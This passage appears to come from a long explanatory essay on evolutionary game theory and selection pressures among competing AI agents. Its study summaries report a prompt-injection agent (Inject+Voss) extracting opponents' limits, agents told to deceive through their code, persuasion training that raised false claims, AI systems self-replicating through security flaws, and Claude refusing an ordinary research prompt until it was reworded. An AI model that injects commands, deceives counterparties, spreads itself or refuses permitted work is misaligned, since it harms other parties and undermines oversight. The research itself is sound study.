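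- a Hawk earns −3r + (1 − r)(4 − 7h)
- a Dove earns 2r + (1 − r)(2 − 2h)

These are equal when (1 − r)(2 − 5h) = 5r. In symbols the condition is (1 − r)(V − hC) = rC, which gives

h = V/C − r/(1 − r)

With r = 0.2, the last term is 0.25, so the stable share of Hawks falls from 40% to 15%, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.76. Hawks vanish once r/(1 − r) reaches V/C, at r = V/(V + C), or 0.29 here. Assortment can let Doves survive even when the prize exceeds the cost of losing. If C is 2, Hawks take over completely when agents meet at random, but Doves can survive once r passes 0.5.

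Assortment also weakens first strikes. A Hawk gains from a first strike only against a delegate that has not attacked, and its own copies always attack. In the first-strike model, rare Hawks can therefore invade Retaliators only if

s > C/[(V + C)(1 − r)]

Retaliators can also spread from small numbers among Hawks if s is below rC/[(V + C)(1 − r)], because Retaliators share the prize with their copies, while Hawks fight their own copies.

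| Assortment (r) | Share of Hawks among Doves | Rate of attack if all delegates are alike | Hawks invade Retaliators if s exceeds | Retaliators invade Hawks if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.71 | never |
| 0.1 | 29% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 27% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 22% | never | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 13% | never | 0.71 |

The third column covers populations in which every delegate attacks some of the time. Assortment reduces aggression less in these populations than in those divided into Hawks and Doves. The rate of attack falls to (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r), which reaches zero only when r is 1. When attacks are rare, a delegate that attacks slightly more often seldom gets into a fight and usually just takes V/2 from its opponent. Unless the opponent is always a copy, the delegate's disposition gains on balance. Baker and colleagues note the same difference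 between fixed and mixed strategies.

It is unclear how large r might be in a market for AI agents. In animals it mostly comes from offspring staying near their parents. The equivalent at the port would be traders who copy set-ups from neighbours on the same quay and then compete with those neighbours for slots. But Baker and colleagues warn that the benefit can disappear if relatives also compete with each other to reproduce. If traders on each quay compared results only among themselves, a quay full of Doves would prosper, but nobody elsewhere would copy it. If a platform kept copies of the same model from dealing with one another, r would be negative and Hawks would become more common than 40%.

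### The secret handshake

Agents can also create assortment themselves by recognising their own kind and treating it differently. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with better payoffs than others. He showed that a newcomer can invade a population stuck in a worse strategy if it can send a signal without lowering its payoff. The newcomer plays the old strategy against anyone who doesn't give the signal and the better strategy against anyone who does. It does as well against the residents as they do against each other, and better against its own kind. Robson called the signal a secret handshake.

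In the first-strike model, for example, a population of Hawks earning −3 each can resist Retaliators when s is 0.5, unless the Retaliators start with more than 70% of the market. Suppose a few delegates put an unusual phrase in their opening message. They attack at once if the other side's message lacks the phrase, and otherwise behave as Retaliators. They earn −3 against Hawks, as Hawks do, but 2 against each other. They can spread from any starting share because they never give an outsider the chance to strike first.

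The main weakness is that an impostor can give the signal and then attack. The damage depends on whether the delegates that exchange the phrase fight back. If they behave as Doves, an impostor takes the whole prize of 4 from each of them, compared with the 2 they get from each other, and its copies spread until the phrase is worthless. If they behave as Retaliators, an impostor at s = 0.5 averages only 0.5 from each of them and does worse than they do while it is rare. It can still win if impostors make up more than 30% of the delegates using the phrase, or if s is above 0.71. Impostors should be common among AI agents, because anyone who copies a prompt also copies the phrase and can turn the copy into an impostor by editing one line.

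The handshake also prevents fights only within a group. If two groups with different phrases each held half the market, every delegate would share half the time and fight the other half, for an average of −0.5.

### Displays of fury

A delegate that knows it is facing a Hawk does best to withdraw. Maynard Smith and Price worked through the consequences of this idea in 1973. If some animals fight recklessly against everyone, others benefit from recognising and avoiding them. Animals then benefit from looking reckless, and the threat displays of some species do resemble uncontrollable rage. Once most of this rage is faked, animals benefit from challenging those who display it. An animal might therefore do best to be truly maniacal in a way that others can recognise but cannot fake.

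Their possible example was musth, a periodic condition of adult male elephants in which a dark fluid runs from glands down the face. Other elephants avoid a male in this state, and after it passes he may keep some of the status he gained.

Recognition of this kind stops retaliation from deterring Hawks. Suppose every delegate can identify a Hawk in advance and all non-Hawks withdraw from it. A Hawk then earns 4 from each of them, instead of the −3 it would earn against a Retaliator. These are the payoffs of the original hawk-dove game, so the population returns to 40% Hawks. Each delegate is right to withdraw, since it gets 0 instead of −3, but Hawks are profitable because the others all withdraw.

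Attackers may also be able to read their opponents, which has the opposite effect. An attacker that inspects each opponent, attacks those that would give way and shares with those that would fight back earns 4 from a Dove but only 2 from a Retaliator. The Dove gets 0 and the Retaliator gets 2. If 1% of delegates behave like this, Doves earn 0.02 less per encounter than Retaliators, so selection now acts against any upward drift in their numbers. Doves still do better than Retaliators against ordinary Hawks, which attack every opponent. Retaliators do better overall if there are more than three selective attackers for every two Hawks.

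An agent that is visibly ready to fight back may only divert attacks to other agents. In *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2023) simulated populations of 100,000 agents, each with a level of resources and a threshold below which its basic needs went unmet. Agents could rob others, submit when robbed, or be violent, which meant fighting back and sometimes attacking an innocent agent by mistake. A robber chose its victim from several agents drawn at random and preferred submissive ones.

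Agents below the threshold robbed others almost regardless of how violent the population was. Toughness protected the agents that displayed it but didn't make robbery much rarer. A lone violent agent did well because robbers always had an easier target. Violence was also an advantage when nearly everyone was violent, because robbers then concentrated on the few agents that were not.

Over a range of poverty levels, the simulated population had two stable states, one of them completely violent, so a population that had become violent in hard times could stay that way after conditions improved. De Courson and colleagues assumed that a violent reputation protects people, so the simulation tests the consequences of that effect, not whether it exists. A few desperate delegates at the port could similarly drive all the others to advertise that they fight back, which would lead to accidental fights.

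### Preferences that others can observe

Whether visible Hawks or visible Retaliators prevail depends on which side gives way, and selection can also act on how readily agents give way. In the 2007 paper *Evolution of Preferences*, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled agents that act on their own preferences, which might include a taste for revenge, but are selected only on their real payoffs. They asked which behaviour could be stable when opponents see each other's preferences and when they don't.

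If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs, meaning that neither side could earn more by changing only its own action. A taste for revenge can't deter opponents who don't know about it. Bad outcomes can then last, such as universal attack in the first-strike model when s is 0.5.

If preferences are visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of behaving would give everyone more if all adopted it. In the running example, nobody attacks and each earns 2. Efficiency alone does not guarantee stability. Dekel and colleagues also found that even a small chance of preferences being observed can upset an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if they were entirely hidden.

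The reasoning resembles that behind the secret handshake, but here the preference itself is the signal. In the earlier mixture of 40% visible Hawks and 60% delegates that withdraw from them, everyone earns 1.2. A new variant that attacks everyone except delegates with its own disposition would at first earn the same 1.2, because the cautious delegates withdraw from it and the Hawks fight it. But when two agents of this variant meet, they share the prize instead of fighting. The variant therefore spreads until nobody else is left, and each agent then earns 2. An ordinary Hawk could not invade this population, because everyone would fight it.

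This population is efficient and has no fights, but every member is ready to attack a stranger on sight. A Retaliator that entered it would be attacked in every encounter. The survivors can therefore be efficient even if there was a good deal of aggression before they reached that state, and even if they would attack any new kind of delegate that arrives later.

### Programs that opponents can read

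Software agents can reveal their dispositions in a way that animals can't, by showing the code that will make their decisions. Game theorists study this in open-source games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's code before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest peaceful program holds back if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise. This works like a secret handshake that an impostor cannot fake, because any program with the same code also behaves the same way. But two such programs will fight if their code differs by even one harmless character. Theorists have studied more tolerant programs that hold back if they can prove certain facts about how the other will act.

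*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested what language models do in this setting, starting with whether they can read strategies. Models read the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

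The experiment then gave agents running on Kimi-K2 three different instructions:

- Payoff maximisers were to score as highly as possible.
- Cooperative maximisers were to do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- Deceptive maximisers were to mislead the opponent where that helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

Pairs of agents played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, an agent could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns a point by taking a coin of their own colour, while taking one of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two. Restraint means leaving the other player's coins alone.

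Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who ran the experiment, put the average payoffs from each pairing into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix, and both the cooperative and the deceptive agents disappeared. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable populations, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive, so the winner depended on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperative agents survived there because tit for tat is easy to write and hard to exploit, whereas there is no such simple strategy for sharing coins on a grid.

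The cooperative agents rarely tried to exploit anyone, but they were not Doves, because their most common adaptation was a countermeasure against something in the opponent's last program. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code intended to mislead, but it gained them little over their opponents. The other agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about readable dispositions. Opponents could read a program but not the instruction behind it, and the agent could replace the program before the next match. The programs relied on the opponent's code mostly in the first match, and afterwards mainly on the history of play. The experiment also compared different instructions, not readable and hidden programs, so it does not show whether readability helped the cooperative agents. In earlier work mentioned in the paper, transparent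 agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to settle on cooperation.

### Reputation from past fights

Most delegates will probably not publish their code, but others may see how their disputes end. Animals from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales also watch their neighbours fight. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* describes a 2001 model by the Cambridge biologist Rufus Johnstone in which this watching could make violence more frequent.

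Johnstone added a third disposition to the hawk-dove game, the eavesdropper, which withdraws from an opponent that won its last encounter and attacks one that lost. Every encounter in the model must have a winner, so when two restrained animals meet, one of them gets the whole prize at random instead of the two dividing it. This leaves their average payoffs unchanged.

The stable mixture, in the formulas that Baker and colleagues give, contains a share V/C of Hawks, as before. Eavesdroppers mostly replace the Doves.

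| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40% | 40% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 46% |
| Doves | 60% | 14% |
| Encounters in which both sides attack | 16% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 1.2 | 0.37 |

Eavesdroppers get useful information, because in this mixture a Hawk wins 74% of its encounters and a Dove only 9%, so a recent winner is more likely to be dangerous. Fights are rarer than they would be if the same number of attacks were made at random. But there are many more attacks, because winning now brings a second reward. After a Hawk wins, the 46% of opponents that are eavesdroppers will give way to it at its next encounter instead of fighting, which is worth about 3.2 on average, on top of the prize of 4.

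Eavesdropping also offsets some of the benefit of copying. Baker and colleagues added assortment to Johnstone's model and found that Doves still take over when r is high enough. But in the running example, a population of Doves needs an r of about 0.57 to keep out eavesdroppers, compared with 0.29 to keep out Hawks. If eavesdroppers often mistake losers for winners, aggression falls back towards the level it would have without eavesdropping.

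Reputation can instead favor agents that are ready to fight. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models an agent that owns something valuable and a challenger that may try to take it. The owner can yield or fight, and a fight leaves both worse off. Before deciding, the challenger can give up a small part of its payoff to learn what the owner did when it was last challenged. If checking lowers the challenger's payoff much less than fighting would, most starting populations end up with owners who are ready to fight and challengers who leave them alone.

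In Johnstone's model, an agent can earn its reputation by attacking, because bystanders see only who won. In Berger and De Silva's, an owner's reputation changes only when someone challenges the owner, so attacking others doesn't improve it. A port would therefore encourage attacks if it published each delegate's record of disputes won, and would encourage Retaliators if it published how each delegate responded when attacked.

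More information can undermine this. When Berger and De Silva let challengers learn exactly how often an owner fights, owners came to fight just often enough that challengers gained nothing by challenging them. Because the owners were now all alike, challengers had no reason to spend resources checking and stopped doing so. Owners then gained nothing by fighting, and eventually challengers took everything and owners yielded. Published code could have the same result, because it reveals the exact probability that a delegate will fight back, and a rival has to spend tokens to read it.

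Johnstone's contestants are also equally strong, so a past win is evidence only of how an opponent behaves. When contestants differ in strength, a past win is also evidence of who would win the next fight, and weak contestants may gain more by avoiding winners than by fighting for a reputation. In a version of the hawk-dove game with such differences, eavesdropping makes aggressive encounters less frequent. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes an experiment with people, by Przepiorka and colleagues, in which reliable reputations for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict and produced a stable ranking, and it reports consistent results for one-off encounters. Delegates that run on the same model with similar resources are close to Johnstone's evenly matched animals. Letting everyone see who won would help more in a market where some delegates reliably beat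 others.

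## Who does the selecting when AI agents compete in a market?

An AI agent disappears from a market only when its principal replaces it, its developer withdraws it or a regulator bans it, whereas an animal that fights badly leaves fewer young whether or not anybody is watching. Which dispositions spread among AI agents therefore depends on what those people want and how much of an agent's behaviour they can see. Some writers expect competition to override people's wishes and produce ruthless agents, while others expect people to shape AI agents much as they shaped dogs.

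### The argument that competition breeds selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, set out the pessimistic view in 2023. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among firms and armed forces decides which ones spread. An organisation that has a person check every decision loses ground to one that doesn't, so oversight weakens and developers' intentions count for less.
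3. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. For example, an agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught.
4. Kinship and repaid favours, which lead animals to help one another, won't protect people. AI agents are not our relatives, and advanced ones may need nothing from us.

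Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

This conclusion is about how AI agents will treat people. Hendrycks accepts that they may well return favours among themselves. Selfishness in this sense also doesn't imply attacking other agents, since selection on individual payoffs prevents Hawks from spreading once Retaliators are common. Even if all four premises are true, they don't settle how delegates will handle conflict with one another.

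### Selection as domestication

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept the first premise but deny that selfishness follows from it. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped those dogs from mating, and this harsh selection produced meek animals.

For Boudry and Friederich, the crucial question is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members breed, and feral if the animals decide for themselves. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. People can also partly predict what a change will do, and firms borrow freely from one another, so AI development doesn't much resemble the slow build-up of small, undirected changes in nature.

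Competition between firms does not have to make their products less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

One objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the objection doesn't explain how selection would make it selfish. Selection would produce selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and acting against it.

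In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues (2026) warn that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests are likely to miss rare, catastrophic failures. Darwin saw a similar limit in farm breeding, where people "can act only on external and visible characters".

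Control over copying also doesn't guarantee a good result. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* counts automated prompt selection as domestication because people define the benchmark. The market for arithmetic answers that charged agents for every token was also domesticated, because its designers set the payments and controlled the copying, but accuracy still collapsed.

Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that selection would favour drives for dominance and self-preservation if such systems copied themselves and competed for computing time and money. The two sides disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to spread. Boudry, in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*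 (2026), considers the danger more distant. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable test of when a deployment has become able to evolve.

### Obedient to the owner, aggressive to others

The comparison with airlines works less well for aggression between agents. Passengers want safe aircraft because a crash would kill them. When a delegate freezes a rival's account, it harms the rival's principal, who is not the delegate's customer and has no say in whether people keep using the delegate.

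Customers may want agents that are aggressive towards outsiders, just as breeders selected some pit bulls and rottweilers for viciousness towards other animals or strangers. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and note that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that states want powerful AI systems but not ones that turn on their makers. A commercial delegate could likewise be honest with its principal and easy to switch off, but act as a Hawk towards everyone else.

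Foresight doesn't prevent this either when each trader chooses only one delegate. A trader surrounded by Doves can work out that a Hawk would earn 4 and a Dove only 2. The trader can also foresee that everyone will be worse off if others choose Hawks too, but choosing a Dove wouldn't stop them.

### Why owners appoint aggressive managers

In economics, the theory of strategic delegation holds that a principal can benefit from a delegate that is more aggressive than the principal's own interests would suggest, because of how rivals react to the delegate. John Vickers published the theory in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed it in 1987.

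Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price minus the unit cost equals 10 minus their total output. If the rival makes q units, a profit-maximising manager makes (10 − q)/2 units. When both managers do this, each firm makes 3.33 units and each owner earns 11.1.

Now suppose an owner rewards the manager for profit plus b for every unit sold. The manager acts as if each unit brought in b more, and makes (10 + b − q)/2 units. The rival's manager sees the contract, expects the extra output and makes less. The table shows what an owner earns when the only choices are no bonus and a bonus of 2. It leaves out the cost of the bonus because the owner can cut the manager's basic salary by the same amount.

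| | Rival pays no bonus | Rival pays a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays no bonus | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Owner pays a bonus | 12.4 | 8.0 |

Each owner does better by paying the bonus, whatever the rival does. When both owners pay it, each firm makes 4 units and each owner earns 8, which is 28% less than if neither had paid it. Owners who could choose a bonus of any size would both choose 2, because the best reply to a rival's bonus of b is (10 − b)/4, which equals b when b is 2.

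These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Owners would therefore end up with aggressive managers whether they work out the best choice in advance or copy whoever did better. Customers benefit because the firms sell more at a lower price.

The calculation depends on the rival seeing the contract. If the rival doesn't know about the bonus, it keeps making 3.33 units. The manager with the bonus then makes 4.33, the owner earns 10.1 instead of 11.1, and the rival earns 7.8. An owner who thinks ahead wouldn't pay a secret bonus. But someone who compared the two firms' profits would see that the firm with the bonus earned more and would copy it. Small markets reward this kind of spite, which lowers the owner's profit but lowers the rival's more.

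AI agents could make such appointments more or less believable. Anyone can test a widely used model and learn how it behaves, which is harder to do with a newly hired manager. But a principal can privately change the delegate's instructions just before the negotiation, so announcing a tough delegate deters rivals only if they can check the version they will face.

### When firms set prices

The incentive reverses if the firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose their products differ slightly, and each firm sells 10 units minus twice its own margin (its price minus its cost per unit) plus its rival's margin. If both managers maximise profit, each sets a margin of 3.33 and each owner earns 22.2.

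A manager with a sales bonus would cut the price to sell more. The rival would then cut its price too, and both owners would lose. Each owner does better by discouraging sales, and in equilibrium each deducts about 0.45 from the manager's pay for every unit sold. Margins rise to 3.64, and each owner earns 23.1. This time the owners' restraint harms their customers, who pay more.

Whether an owner wants an aggressive delegate depends on how the other side responds. When a rival expands output, a firm does best to produce less, but when a rival cuts prices, it does best to cut its own. The port has some opponents that withdraw and others that fight back, and a delegate known to be a Hawk does well against the first kind and badly against the second. If most of the other traders have already committed to Retaliators, a trader has no reason to appoint a Hawk.

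### Choosing a model means choosing a disposition

Principals may also choose an aggressive delegate without meaning to. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) play five games against one another. Every pairing played 300 separate one-round games, scored from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best.

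One of the games was Chicken, the hawk-dove game with attacking called "daring". Another was a contest over output like the one between the two firms.

| Model | Chicken | Output contest |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 |

In Chicken, the smallest Granite model (3 billion parameters) never dared and had the highest score, while the middle one (8 billion) dared 96% of the time and had the lowest. The largest also never dared. A firm that moved from the smallest model to the middle one, perhaps to get better writing, would have replaced a Dove with a Hawk. Larger models also did not reliably score higher, as the correlation between size and score across all the games was only 0.37.

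In the output contest, the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models restrained their output. The largest Llama model came first, probably because it benefited from its opponents' restraint. In the two-firm example, if one firm makes only 2.5 units to keep the price up, the other earns 12.5 by doing the same and 14.1 by making 3.75. Strategic delegation can't explain the Llama model's success, because the models didn't know whom they were facing, so its opponents had no reason to cut their output in response to its aggression.

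The results show which dispositions did well against these ten models, but not which would last as the mix of models changed. If principals copied the largest Llama model, its copies would meet one another more often and have fewer restrained opponents to exploit. In Chicken, daring would earn higher payoffs as daring models became rarer.

Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that decide which model to use. The most successful was a simple one that tried out models, tracked their results and increasingly used those that had done well. It aimed for both high scores and low running costs. Against fixed opponents, it averaged 87.4 in Chicken and 39.4 in the output contest. A program that asked a language model to reflect on past rounds averaged 80.6 and 18.1.

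A firm that installed such a program would define success but no longer choose a disposition. The program would select whichever model succeeded, whether by attacking or by holding back. Under Boudry's definition, this would still be domestication, but it's closer to blind selection than to a breeder choosing a gentle puppy.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

Which delegate looks better can depend on how the principal measures success. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

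Another model rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and concern for the other side) and for dominance (assertiveness and focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, they also earned more overall. When they did reach a deal, however, warm agents got less out of it, while dominant agents got more but reduced the two sides' combined gain. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

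A principal who looks only at signed contracts could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a warm delegate closes eight deals out of ten, worth 10 each, and a cold one closes six, worth 12 each. The warm delegate earns 80 and the cold one 72, but the cold one looks better on paper because each of its signed contracts is worth more. These figures are invented, but warm agents in the contest also closed more deals on worse terms.

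Prompt injection was the closest thing in the contest to an attack, as opposed to hard bargaining. It means hiding commands in a message so that the AI system reading it obeys them. An agent called Inject+Voss used it to make opponents reveal what they were willing to accept, then pressed them with questions whenever they offered less. It gained more for its own side than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings of the experience were in the bottom 4% of the contest.

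Inject+Voss didn't win overall, because the rules also counted opponents' ratings. The winner prepared at length before negotiating and had safeguards against opponents extracting its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, gained more for itself than about 93% of the agents, and got better ratings from opponents than about 97% did.

The best strategy therefore depended on the scoring rule. A principal who counted only gains would have copied the attacker. An opponent's opinion affects a principal's earnings only if the two meet again or the opponent tells others, but Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters. The person who wrote the Inject+Voss prompt said they worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so businesses may already be using similar methods.

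### Training models to win an audience

Sometimes the other party to a deal does the selecting. For example, a customer chooses between two sales pitches, and the seller then uses more pitches like the one the customer chose. One might expect this to favour honesty, since customers don't want sellers to deceive them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

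With this second method, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the original models. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found problems in their messages before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
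| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the rises were small in absolute terms. The largest relative rise, 189% for Qwen's false claims in posts, brought the rate to only about one post in twenty. Llama's rate of false claims in posts fell, so training on an audience's preferences doesn't always make a model less honest.

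The simulated customers could not check a pitch against the product. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Selectors can thus favour an appealing trait that harms them if they cannot see the harm.

The campaign statements come closer to aggression between rivals. One changed from describing the candidate as a defender of the Constitution to accusing the "radical progressive left" of assaulting it. Voters who enjoy an attack on someone else have even less reason to reject it than customers have to reject a false sales pitch.

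### Users, developers and regulators

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe training as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. They expect that selection after release could become more relevant, as developers and users discard agents that perform badly. Competition with other adapting agents could strengthen these pressures. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats training as the development of one individual, and selection as people keeping, modifying, imitating or abandoning whole trained models. In both accounts, a model's disposition towards other agents depends on decisions by several groups of people.

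Users are one of these groups, and they include large firms. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated negotiation system from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. A firm that tries two negotiating agents can compare the prices they get, but it is much less likely to learn how they treated the other side's agents.

Developers choose for many delegates at once, which can give them a reason for restraint that a single user lacks. Suppose that one developer supplies a share m of the delegates at the port and gives them all the same disposition, while all the other delegates are Doves. If the developer makes its delegates Hawks, each averages

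−3m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 7m

If the developer makes its agents Doves, each gets a payoff of 2. Making them Hawks is better for its customers only if its market share, m, is below 2/7, or about 29%. If a bigger developer made its agents Hawks, its customers would lose more by fighting one another than they would gain from outsiders.

But a single user who switches to a Hawk raises their payoff from 2 to 4, no matter how big the developer is. The developer's restraint therefore lasts only if users can't easily change their delegates' dispositions. A big developer could also have its delegates spare one another and attack everyone else's.

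Developers also select against behaviour that harms their own users. Boudry observes that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its developer rushes to change the model. But this kind of selection wouldn't necessarily remove a model that attacked other agents on its principal's instructions.

Regulators are the selectors most likely to act for the people whom agents harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. But rules work best against harms that regulators can specify in advance. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI can cause harm in many ways. One delegate could also attack another legally, for example by filing a complaint at the port.

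How regulators and developers remove aggressive delegates matters as well as how often. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once. It uses a model by Brennan and Lo in which selection under such shared risks favours the type with the highest average logarithm of growth, not the highest average growth. The logarithm matters because growth compounds, so one very bad period can cancel many good ones.

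Suppose a restrained model gains 10% more users every month. An aggressive one gains 20% in most months, but one month in twenty an incident leads the authorities to restrict it, and it loses 90% of its users. Its average growth is 14.5% a month, higher than the restrained model's. Yet over twenty months with one such incident, its users multiply by only 3.2, while the restrained model's multiply by 6.7.

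If the authorities instead acted against individual accounts, so that the same losses fell on a random twentieth of the aggressive model's users each month, the model's numbers would grow by 14.5% a month and multiply by 15. Restricting a whole model can therefore select against aggression when penalties of the same average size on individual delegates would not. This works only if the aggression comes from the model, because traders who put an aggressive instruction in their own prompts can move it to another model the same day.

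## What happened when populations of language-model agents were put under selection?

Since 2024, researchers have had language models write or play strategies for simple games, then copied the strategies that earned the most. When agents met in pairs for many rounds and made no mistakes, those that cooperated but retaliated usually displaced aggressive ones. In large groups whose members could not see who had done what, selfish agents mostly took over. A victim can still respond in all of these games, so the results cover restraint and exploitation but not first strikes.

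### Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
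| A player that cooperates earns | 3 | 0 |
| A player that defects earns | 5 | 1 |

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so a player that defected for a one-off gain of 2 could lose 2 in every later round if its opponent stopped cooperating.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt:

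- A direct prompt described the game and asked for a strategy.
- A self-critique prompt then had the model list the faults in its strategy and rewrite it.
- A story prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade rules, without any language from game theory.

In one of the original stories, academics could share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this story, so the researchers changed its setting to commercial engineering.

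They then ran a Moran process with 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At every step all the agents played one another, each using a program drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. The process ended when only one attitude was left. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

The cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperated in the first round and then played roughly tit for tat, so they were not Doves. The experiment therefore pitted aggressors against agents ready to retaliate.

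Because agents drew a new program for each match, selection could favour an attitude but not a particular program. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure the typical behaviour that a prompt produces. A trader who copied a rival's exact prompt would copy more of its strategy, so a real market might produce better aggressive strategies than the study did, or better defences.

From equal starting numbers, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

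### Four newer models

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran the selection process 500 times under each condition. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. An aggressive majority means eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. In the columns with errors, every move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

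| Model | Prompt | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| | Story | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| | Self-critique | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
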